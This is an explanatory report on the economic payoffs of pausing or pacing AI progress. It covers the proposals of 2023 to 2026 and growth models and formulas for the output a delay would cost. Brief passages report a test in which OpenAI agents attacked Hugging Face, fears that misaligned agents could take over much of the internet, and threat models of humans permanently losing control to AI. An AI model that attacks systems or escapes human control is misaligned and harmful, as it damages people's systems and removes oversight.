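# The economic payoffs of slowing or pacing AI progress over the long run

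## What does it mean to slow AI, and what payoffs are at stake?

The speed at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves is partly a choice. Developers decide how much to spend on building stronger models, and governments can push them to go faster or slower. Slowing AI would mean that the same abilities arrive later, or build up more gradually, than on the present path. Researchers, executives and politicians have argued over whether to do this since 2023, and much more intensely since the summer of 2026. Much of the argument concerns safety. The rest concerns what people would give up in income and health if AI's benefits came later, and what they would get in return.

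AI capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do. Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. A growth driver is anything that sustains this growth, such as research effort, education or AI capability. Output can rise because an economy uses more inputs (hours of work, and the machines and buildings that economists call capital) or because it gets more out of the inputs it has. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, measures the second kind of gain, and economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution. Suppose output grows by 2 percent in a year when hours worked stay flat and capital grows by 3 percent. If a third of national income goes to the owners of capital, the standard calculation attributes a third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point of output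 growth, to capital. The remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity.

AI raises output through both capital and productivity. A new data centre is capital, and the spending on it raises output in the year of construction. A model that lets a biologist do more work in an hour raises total factor productivity, usually with a lag, because laboratories and firms first have to work out how to use it. A slowdown can reduce one of these effects without changing the other much.

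### Pause, pacing, delayed release and slower adoption

"Slowing AI" covers at least four different things, and they postpone different benefits.

A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time but leaves existing models on the market. Rodriguez (2026) pointed out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today, and businesses would keep finding new uses for them. A pause postpones whatever only a stronger model could do.

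Under pacing, AI capabilities keep improving, but more slowly than they otherwise would. Companies need not do less overall. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the think tank Institute for Progress, would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation in AI research. Past a threshold, companies would have reasons to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI faster. This would delay some benefits of AI and bring others forward.

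In a delayed release, a company finishes a model but withholds it from the public for a while, typically to test it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this sharply from pacing, because withholding a model does not slow the growth of capabilities. The developer can still use the model internally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's safety pledges. Anthropic itself had access to Mythos during those four months.

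Slower adoption means that existing technology spreads more slowly through firms and households, a process called diffusion. High prices, cautious managers or a ban on new data centres can all slow diffusion while the best models keep improving. The benefits lost are ones already within reach, which a pause does not affect. Fist and colleagues argue that any measure worth taking should slow diffusion as little as possible. They worry that public anger at AI's disruptions could produce blunt laws, such as broad bans on data centres.

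### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The first widely known proposal to pause AI development was a 2023 open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, did not sign, and the labs kept training. Some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, opposed the letter because they thought it ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

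The idea came back in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,300 employees, from every US company at the frontier of AI capability, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing "automated AI development". This means using AI to build better AI, also known as recursive self-improvement. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read the letter as resting on three claims: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good answer to the danger.

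The letter left open what pacing would consist of. Within about a week the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, had sketched four options for the United States. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets them out roughly in order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
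- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. About 5 percent would remain for making models more capable.
- A limit on which models may help with AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would estimate. The group's example is a chance of existential catastrophe below 1 percent per month.

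The group counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, whereas most other participants distinguish the two. It recommended choosing either the computing shares or the limit on research models, not both, and saw the pause as a stopgap. In August it considered the risk ceiling the best option in principle, though hard to carry out well; by December it preferred limits on computing power for research. Under its larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would together pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

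Amodei's proposal drew far more attention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used it for safety work. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because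 the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Several of his rivals, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed in public, but the two governments that matter most, the US and China, did not. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that US President Donald Trump called the industry's fears "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that his former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* quoted China's foreign ministry criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in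 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

US antitrust law is also an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. A pacing agreement is a promise among competitors to hold back a product, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat it as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, which is one reason the companies keep asking for government involvement.

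Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The fifth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

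Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI capabilities. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the median result, that wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delayed the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Postponing training for six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These are medians of very wide distributions from a single group's model, but the difference between the length of a halt and the delay in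 capabilities matters for any economic estimate, because a slowdown's costs and benefits depend on the delay. That delay can be much shorter than the halt, or somewhat longer when a wait recurs with every new model.

Critics of the second essay mostly thought it too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near a cliff. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company moved its training date. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill for it with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which 67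 percent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Trump could veto strong rules, and Wiblin doubts that the new Congress, though friendlier to regulation than the last, has the votes to override him.

### The ledger

The consequences of any of these proposals fall into four entries, two of which normally count against slowing and two in its favour:

payoff of slowing = time gained for adjustment + risk avoided − benefits postponed − investment lost

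The total payoff of slowing AI can be positive or negative, and choosing the faster path over the slower one has the same payoff with the sign reversed. The components of the payoff are measured in different units (dollars, lives, probabilities) and fall in different years, so adding them up requires assumptions about how to convert one into another.

Postponed benefits are the goods, income and years of life that people miss because AI's contributions arrive late. Amodei, who wants to slow down, points out that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay means deaths that would not otherwise have happened, whereas people can still enjoy most of the gains from a richer economy that arrives a year late. The loss also depends on how many of the benefits require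 stronger models. Semafor's columnist argues that current capabilities could already drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. The more this is true, the less people would lose from a pause.

If slowing AI reduced investment, the loss would affect the economy immediately. Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI-related investment probably accounted for half of the US economy's roughly 2 percent growth over the past year, or about one percentage point, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Analysts expect capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to exceed a combined $1 trillion in 2027, and the market strategist Anthony Saglimbene expects such spending to slow if AI development does. The size of the drop would depend on how AI is slowed. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, most computing power would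 go to paying customers, so companies would still have some reason to build data centres.

The payoff from extra time to adjust is the hardest to quantify. Slowing AI gives workers more time to change occupations, firms more time to reorganise, and legislatures more time to write rules before the next systems arrive. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the risks of moving too fast, and wants the public to have more time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

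Slowing AI could reduce risks ranging from costly accidents to human extinction. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An economy can recover from that. The AI Futures Project is concerned with the permanent loss of human control and possible extinction, which would wipe out present and all future benefits, so a small change in the probability can have a large effect on the total payoff. Slowing may also raise the risk if careful developers slow down and a less careful one takes the lead. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

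## How do slow changes in a growth driver add up over decades?

A small difference in growth rates makes little difference to income for several years but a large one over decades, because growth compounds. Income per person in the United States grew by 2.03 percent a year between 1870 and 2007, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*, and is now about $90,000. Forty more years of growth at 2 percent would raise it to about $199,000, compared with $134,000 at 1 percent and $294,000 at 3 percent. Income per person would then be 48 percent higher with 3 percent growth than with 2 percent, though the gap would be only 5 percent after the first five years.

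Few policies change a country's growth rate for 40 years. A burst of invention or a lost year of research changes it only temporarily. Economists call the result a level effect if the economy ends up permanently richer or poorer by a fixed percentage but its long-run growth rate stays the same. In a growth effect, the long-run rate changes, so the gap in income widens every year. The table compares the two for an economy that starts at $90,000 per person and would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year.

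| Years from the start | Lead if growth is 2.1 percent for one year, then 2 percent (level effect) | Lead if growth is 2.1 percent every year (growth effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent ($90) | 0.1 percent ($90) |
| 10 | 0.1 percent ($108) | 1.0 percent ($1,080) |
| 40 | 0.1 percent ($195) | 4.0 percent ($7,900) |
| 80 | 0.1 percent ($430) | 8.2 percent ($35,800) |

### What one slightly faster year is worth

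In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy argues that a level effect, a lasting increase in output without a lasting increase in its growth rate, is reason enough to want faster growth. Advocates of faster growth usually argue from growth effects, which are lasting increases in the growth rate. Clancy, who works on a fund to speed up innovation at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asked what it would be worth to raise US growth from 2 to 2.1 percent for a single year.

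Clancy began with income. An extra 0.1 percent of $90,000 is $90 per person, or $30.6 billion a year across 340 million Americans. He assumed that the average American, who is about 40, will work until 65, so he counted this gain for 25 years and got $765 billion.

US life expectancy has risen by roughly 0.1 years per year for several decades. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, so Clancy assumed life expectancy would also rise 5 percent faster, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the low end, this gain is worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion for the country. The income and health gains together are worth about $1.2 trillion.

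Clancy acknowledges that he took shortcuts. He held the $90 fixed, though it should rise with income to about $145 by the twenty-fifth year, and he left out the benefits to people born later. Both choices lower the estimate. He also gave a dollar in 2050 the same weight as a dollar today, which raises it. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) uses a fuller model that simulates the economy for 300 years, with and without the faster year, and calculates the cash payment today that would leave people as well off as the faster year would. With its default settings, Clancy again gets $1.2 trillion, so the shortcuts roughly cancel out.

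The health figure is the less certain of the two. It assumes that technology drives the whole rise in life expectancy and that medicine speeds up as much as everything else. It also depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a year of life. At $1.5 million, health alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion.

The most important assumption is that the gain is never lost. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly, drops back to the old pace and stays ahead for good. *What is progress worth?*, the explainer for the calculator, describes trend growth as compounding from a higher base after the boost. Clancy's full model can also handle boosts that fade, but the public controls leave that option out. If growth slowed instead, a year at 1.9 percent would cost about $1.2 trillion, a figure an opponent of pausing AI could cite. But whether the gain or loss lasts depends on where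 new technology comes from.

### The idea-production equation

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, works with a simple equation for the growth of technology:

g = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, S is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. A lower λ means growth less than doubles, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, a 1 percent higher level of technology lowers the growth rate by about 3 percent, for example from 1.00 to 0.97 percent a year.

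There is good evidence that β is above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and found the same pattern everywhere it looked. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen steeply since the 1930s while productivity growth has held steady or declined, which fits a β of about 3 if λ is 1. Estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

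The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. For g to stay constant, the help from rising effort has to offset exactly the drag from ideas getting harder. If effort grows at rate n, then S^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at βg. Setting these equal gives

g = λn / β

In this formula, long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing at 1 percent. US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. Jones sees this slowdown as a warning, because a permanent one would eventually slow technology growth by the same proportion.

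The equation also determines how quickly technology responds to a change in effort. Suppose technology is 1 percent below the path that its research effort can sustain. Ideas are then slightly easier to find, and technology grows by 1.03 percent a year instead of 1 percent. In one year it makes up 0.03 percentage points, or 3 percent of the gap. More generally, a small gap closes at a rate of βg per year and halves every ln 2 / (βg) years. With β = 3 and g = 1 percent, the gap halves about every 23 years (0.693 / 0.03).

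If research effort rises by 10 percent and stays 10 percent above its old path, technology eventually ends up 3.2 percent above its old path (a factor of 1.1^(1/3)). Growth in technology jumps at once from 1 to 1.1 percent a year, then drifts back toward 1 percent as the easier ideas run out. Technology is 0.9 percent ahead of its old path after 10 years, 1.6 percent after 23 years (half the eventual gain), 2.5 percent after 50 years and 3.1 percent after a century. If growth had stayed at 1.1 percent, the lead after a century would have been about 10 percent. The permanent increase in research effort raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

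A one-year burst of research does even less for the long run. When effort returns to its old path, technology is above the level that this effort can sustain, and the lead shrinks by about 3 percent a year. Applying this to Clancy's calculation cuts the income gain over 25 years from $765 billion to about $540 billion and the total to roughly $1 trillion. That is not a big change, but the difference becomes large over a century. If the lead were permanent, the extra $90 per person would have grown to about $650 a year by then, because overall income would be so much higher. If the lead fades, it would be down to about $30. A setback fades at the same rate, because when researchers lose a year, their successors can still find the ideas they missed.

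These speeds are less certain than the end points. Because βg equals λn, the pace of adjustment depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work, which nobody has measured well. If λ were 0.5, β would have to be 1.5 to fit the same history. Ten percent more effort would still eventually raise technology by 3.2 percent, but half of that gain would take 46 years.

### Level effects can last for generations

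Level effects can sound like a disappointment, but most of the growth that Americans have experienced since 1950 consists of them. Jones splits the 2 percent yearly rise in income per person into its sources:

- 0.7 percentage points from a rising share of people doing research
- 0.5 from more education
- 0.3 from putting talent and capital to better use, for instance as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined
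- 0.2 from a larger share of the population in work
- 0.3 from population growth, which brings more researchers

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely. The others have limits, since no society can send everyone into research or keep people in school all their lives. Jones concludes that growth could eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year unless something new comes along. His breakdown is a rough calculation, and he says the figure for better use of talent and capital is especially uncertain. Still, the four drivers that can only produce level effects together supplied more than 80 percent of growth for half a century by moving slowly in one direction.

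Jones suggests that the world's research workforce could still grow threefold or sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which in his model would eventually raise income by 44 or 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that century.

### School reform, where the gains wait for new workers

Education has an additional delay, because better schools don't raise output until their students start work. Hanushek and Woessmann (2010), in *How much do Educational Outcomes Matter in OECD Countries?*, simulated this delay for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Across 24 member countries between 1960 and 2000, they found that economies grew about 1.9 percentage points a year faster where students scored one standard deviation higher on international tests. They then modeled every member raising its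 scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, or 25 points on the PISA test for 15-year-olds.

Hanushek and Woessmann model a school reform that starts in 2010 and takes 20 years to reach full strength. At that point most workers still come from the old schools. The last of these workers retire 40 years later, so the full effect, 0.47 percentage points of extra growth a year, arrives only in 2070. Discounting future gains by 3 percent a year, Hanushek and Woessmann value the reform at $123 trillion up to 2090.

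That calculation treats better schooling as having a growth effect. A second version treats it as having a level effect, with income moving halfway to its new long-run path in about 38 years. Extra growth then peaks at 0.28 percentage points around 2060 and falls to 0.18 points by 2090 and 0.06 points by 2150, but the reform is still worth $90 trillion. Economists have argued for decades about which model is right, and over 80 years the choice changes the estimated value by about a quarter.

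The estimated gains depend heavily on the time horizon. In the growth-effect version of the model, a larger reform that brings every country up to Finland's scores yields $36 trillion by 2050, $275 trillion by 2090 and $948 trillion by 2150. The gains to 2050 are only 13 percent of the gains to 2090. The choice of model also matters more over longer periods. The level-effect version gives 81 percent of the growth-effect value up to 2050, but only 44 percent up to 2150.

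The dollar figures are less certain than the timing, which depends mainly on how long people stay in school and at work. The figures rely on the pattern across 24 countries holding for a country that improves its own schools. They also rely on governments knowing how to improve schools, although Hanushek and Woessmann note that many reforms have fallen short. Statistical error alone means the larger reform could be worth anywhere from $164 trillion to $406 trillion.

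Between 2013 and 2024, the maths and reading scores of American eighth-graders fell by 0.28 standard deviations, and only half of that drop happened during the pandemic years. Hanushek (2026), in *Putting Pandemic Learning Loss in Perspective*, estimates that US output would be 6 percent higher on average for the rest of the century if scores had stayed at their 2013 level. He puts the total loss at about three times the current annual output of $31 trillion. This loss is a projection, but more than 50 million students have already left school since 2013, and most of them have decades of work ahead.

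### What changes if AI can do research

AI could be another slow driver. If it makes scientists, say, 10 percent more productive, it raises S by 10 percent and technology by about 3 percent over several decades. Researchers have long had such tools, including microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers. Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that US income has still grown by about 2 percent a year since 1880. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next such invention. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy.

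The equation behaves differently if AI replaces researchers. Human research effort can only grow as fast as the number of people who do research. Machines can multiply as fast as the economy can build them, and a more advanced economy builds more of them. Jones's 2021 paper works out the case in which machines do a share α of research tasks. The stock of machines grows with output, and output grows with technology, so part of each advance comes back as additional research. Long-run growth rises from n/β to

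g = n / (β − α)

where n is now the growth rate of the population and λ is 1. With β = 3, automating half of research would raise long-run growth by a fifth, and automating all of it would raise it by half. These are growth effects, unlike the gain from 10 percent more scientists. If β is smaller the consequences are much more dramatic. At β = 2/3, growth would accelerate without limit once machines did two-thirds of research, assuming there is no limit to the ideas left to discover.

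The loop is tightest where AI improves AI. In that case A is the level of AI technology, which is a narrower thing than the technology of the whole economy. Suppose that a 1 percent better AI gets η percent more research out of the same chips. Research effort then contains a term A^η, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λη − β). There are three cases:

- If λη is less than β, a lead still slows further progress, though by less than before, and it fades in the end.
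- If λη equals β, the lead lasts for good, as in Clancy's calculation.
- If λη is greater than β, the lead speeds up further progress and widens.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine which case applies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. This would put AI, for now, in the first case, where a lead fades.

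Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a less decisive result. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in two respects: how much research it does per chip, and the share of research tasks it can do at all. Neither can make up for the other, because a million copies of a weak model still can't do a task that is beyond it. He estimates that capability is improving fast enough. For efficiency, he estimates the ratio λη/β at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, but with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. That figure is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out the chips needed to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could hold research back.

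The estimates are too close to the threshold to tell yet whether the gap left by a year's delay in AI research would close or widen over time. Knowing the answer for AI technology would not settle the question for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could rapidly get better at the narrow skills that improve AI without improving as quickly at most other work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about weak links, the tasks that AI cannot do well and that limit total output however cheap other tasks become. Even if AI can do many research tasks, for example, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones expects the large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

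## What does a delay cost in lost output?

The output lost to a delay depends mostly on the kind of gain it postpones. AI might raise output once (a level effect) or raise the growth rate permanently (a growth effect). Growth might also accelerate, with the rate rising every year.

Economists disagree about the shape and size of AI's effect on output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches as much as 18 percent a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the possible paths of output after human-level AI as "radically assumption-sensitive". Any inputs are therefore illustrative. The examples start from US output of $31 trillion a year and 2 percent annual growth without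 AI, and they do not discount future dollars unless a discount rate is given.

### A one-off gain

Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent and growth then continues at 2 percent. If the gain arrives late, the loss is

lost output = b × Y × D

where b is the size of the gain as a share of output, Y is yearly output and D is the delay in years. A one-year delay costs 0.10 × $31 trillion, or $3.1 trillion, which is a tenth of one year's output. Once the gain arrives, the economy is exactly where it would have been, and the losses stop. With Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, the same delay would cost about $220 billion.

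Slow adoption barely changes the total loss. If firms take ten years to realise the 10 percent gain, a one-year delay lowers output by about 1 percent in each of ten years, which again adds up to a tenth of one year's output.

The discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future benefits, also matters less than one might expect. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Summers, 2022) adjusts for benefits that start D years late by multiplying the value of a lasting percentage gain in output by e^(−(r−g)D), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. Growth partly offsets discounting because a later gain applies to a bigger economy. A lasting 10 percent gain is worth $103 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate and $155 trillion at 4 percent, but a one-year delay costs about $3.1 trillion in both cases.

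A delayed release can cost less than this because some people use the model in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release models that anyone can download, calculates the discounted value of benefits that flow at one rate during the wait and at another after release. If selected users produce half of the benefit before the public release, the delay costs half as much as it would if nobody had access.

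### Permanently faster growth

Now suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 4 percent for good. During a one-year delay the economy grows by 2 percent instead of 4. Afterwards it grows at 4 percent, like the economy without the delay, but from a lower base. At every later date,

output with the delay ÷ output without it = e^(−(g1 − g0)D)

where g0 is growth during the delay and g1 is growth after it. With g1 at 4 percent, one year's delay leaves output 2.0 percent lower at every later date. With g1 at 10 percent, the permanent gap is 7.7 percent. The research organisation RAND estimated, with a growth model for 2025 to 2045, that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If that boost were permanent, a year's delay would cost 3.7 percent of output for good.

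The percentage loss stays the same while the economy grows, so the dollar loss grows too. In the 4 percent case, the gap is $0.6 trillion a year at the end of the first year and $3.0 trillion a year after four decades. The total over 40 years is about $60 trillion, nearly twenty times the cost of delaying the one-off gain. But the delayed economy reaches each level of output only six months late, because it grew at 2 percent during the year of delay, as much as it would have grown in six months at 4 percent.

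The output lost to a delay depends as much on growth during the delay as on growth after it. Jones and Summers imagine a country that stops all investment in innovation for one year and then resumes the same projects. They assume that nothing else raises productivity, so growth falls from 1.8 percent to zero for the year, and each level of productivity arrives a year late. Output is about 1.8 percent lower from then on. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, similarly considers a one-year pause in science, but assumes that growth only dips because some progress continues without new science. Output is then permanently 0.25 percent lower.

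An AI pause resembles Clancy's case more than Jones and Summers's, because existing models would keep spreading through the economy. If those models alone could raise growth to 3 percent, a pause that delayed 4 percent growth by a year would lower output at every later date by 1 percent instead of 2 percent.

One projection that Cunningham (2025) collected combines a one-off gain in output with an extra percentage point of growth every year, and output nearly doubles in 20 years. Delaying both by a year would lose one year of the one-off gain and leave output 1 percent lower permanently.

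### Accelerating growth

If growth accelerates, a delay moves the whole take-off to a later date. The loss depends on how fast the economy without the delay is growing by then. At any date after the delay has ended,

share of output lost = 1 − e^(−(ḡ − g0)D)

where ḡ is that economy's average growth rate over the most recent D years. When growth returns to 2 percent after a one-off gain, ḡ equals g0 and the loss is zero. When growth settles at 4 percent, the loss settles at 2.0 percent. When growth keeps rising, so does the loss.

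The table shows the share of output lost to a one-year delay. In the last column, growth starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point every year.

| Time since the gains would have begun | One-off gain of 10 percent | Growth rises from 2 to 4 percent | Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent | Growth keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 3.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
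| 5 years | 0 | 2.0 percent | 7.7 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 10 years | 0 | 2.0 percent | 7.7 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 20 years | 0 | 2.0 percent | 7.7 percent | 17.7 percent |

The accelerating case appears to have the smallest output loss at six months but has the largest at ten years. Measuring losses soon after a slowdown would therefore reveal little about the long-run cost.

Cunningham (2026) models an extreme case. He treats artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can) as extra labour in a standard growth model, starting at the equivalent of 100 million workers and doubling every year. Capital grows along with labour, so output soon roughly doubles every year too. A one-year delay then leaves output at about half of what it would have been.

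The AI Futures Project's plan involves a longer delay, postponing superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Delaying the accelerating path in the table by ten years would leave output at 2.5 times today's level after 20 years, instead of 11 times. This overstates the output the plan would lose, because useful AI would keep improving before superintelligence.

The loss also depends on whether the acceleration ever stops. If growth levelled off at 10 percent, a one-year delay would permanently lower output by 7.7 percent. If output rose to ten times its old trend and growth then fell back to 2 percent, the delayed economy would catch up completely. But there would still be a one-time loss of about nine times the old yearly output, or $280 trillion, which is less than one year's output in the new economy.

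### Half speed for two years

Few proposals would stop progress completely, but a slower pace converts easily into a delay. If AI improves at a fraction s of its normal speed for T years, it ends up

D = (1 − s) × T

years behind. Half speed for two years puts it one year behind, as does a full stop for one year or 90 percent speed for ten years. After two years, progress at half speed has reached the same point as a one-year halt followed by a year at full speed. Half speed is slightly cheaper because some of the gains arrive during the first year.

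This conversion fits the AI Futures Project's definition of pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. It also depends on what counts as normal speed. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball, who signed the AI employees' letter in the summer of 2026, wrote that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Suppose AI progress would otherwise speed up to four times its present pace and a rule held it to twice that pace. Two years under the rule would put AI a year behind its unrestricted path, even though models would be improving twice as fast as they do now.

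D is how long capabilities are delayed, not how long the policy lasts. Lifland modelled a six-week postponement of training, and setting D to six weeks in that case would overstate the lost output by a factor of about 15 to 20.

### Catching up or falling further behind

The formulas so far assume that progress after the delay runs at the speed it would have had anyway. It might instead run faster, for instance because companies kept buying chips during a pause, or tight rules might slow it permanently. The next table again uses 4 percent growth as the baseline and compares three outcomes: a one-year delay that the economy makes up over the following ten years, a one-year delay that it never makes up, and a permanent slowdown to 3 percent growth.

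| | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 20 years | Gap after 40 years | Output lost over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes over ten years | 1.2 percent | 0 | 0 | $4 trillion |
| Gap is permanent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | $60 trillion |
| Slowdown never ends | 4.9 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent | $670 trillion |

Without any delay, the economy would produce about $3,100 trillion over the same 40 years, so the three losses are roughly 0.1, 2 and 22 percent of the total. Someone who quotes the cost of "slowing AI" without saying what happens afterwards could mean any of the three.

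Closing the gap within ten years would be quick compared with ordinary research, where middle estimates suggest that a setback fades by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, the 40-year loss would be about $31 trillion, half the loss from a permanent gap. It is uncertain whether AI research would recover this way, because estimates of its feedback loop range from values at which gaps close to values at which they widen.

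A scenario on the investment blog Bayesian Investor assumes a two-year international pause from 2028, followed by regulation that holds AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. In the model, AI revenue is $1.2 trillion instead of $2.4 trillion in 2029, and $26 trillion instead of $201 trillion in 2040. If revenue had grown at the unrestricted rates after the pause, it would have stayed at about half of the no-pause figure and reached roughly $100 trillion in 2040. The slower progress after the pause therefore accounts for about $75 trillion of the $175 trillion gap.

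These are guesses by one investor, who calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and $201 trillion is more than the world economy now produces in a year. Still, the model's predicted drop in share prices depends more on how strict regulation is after the pause than on how long the pause lasts. Lengthening the pause from one year to four increases the initial fall in the S&P 500 from 27.5 to 29.6 percent, while moving from weak to aggressive regulation afterwards increases it from 24.5 to 30.3 percent.

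### When the loss adds up to infinity

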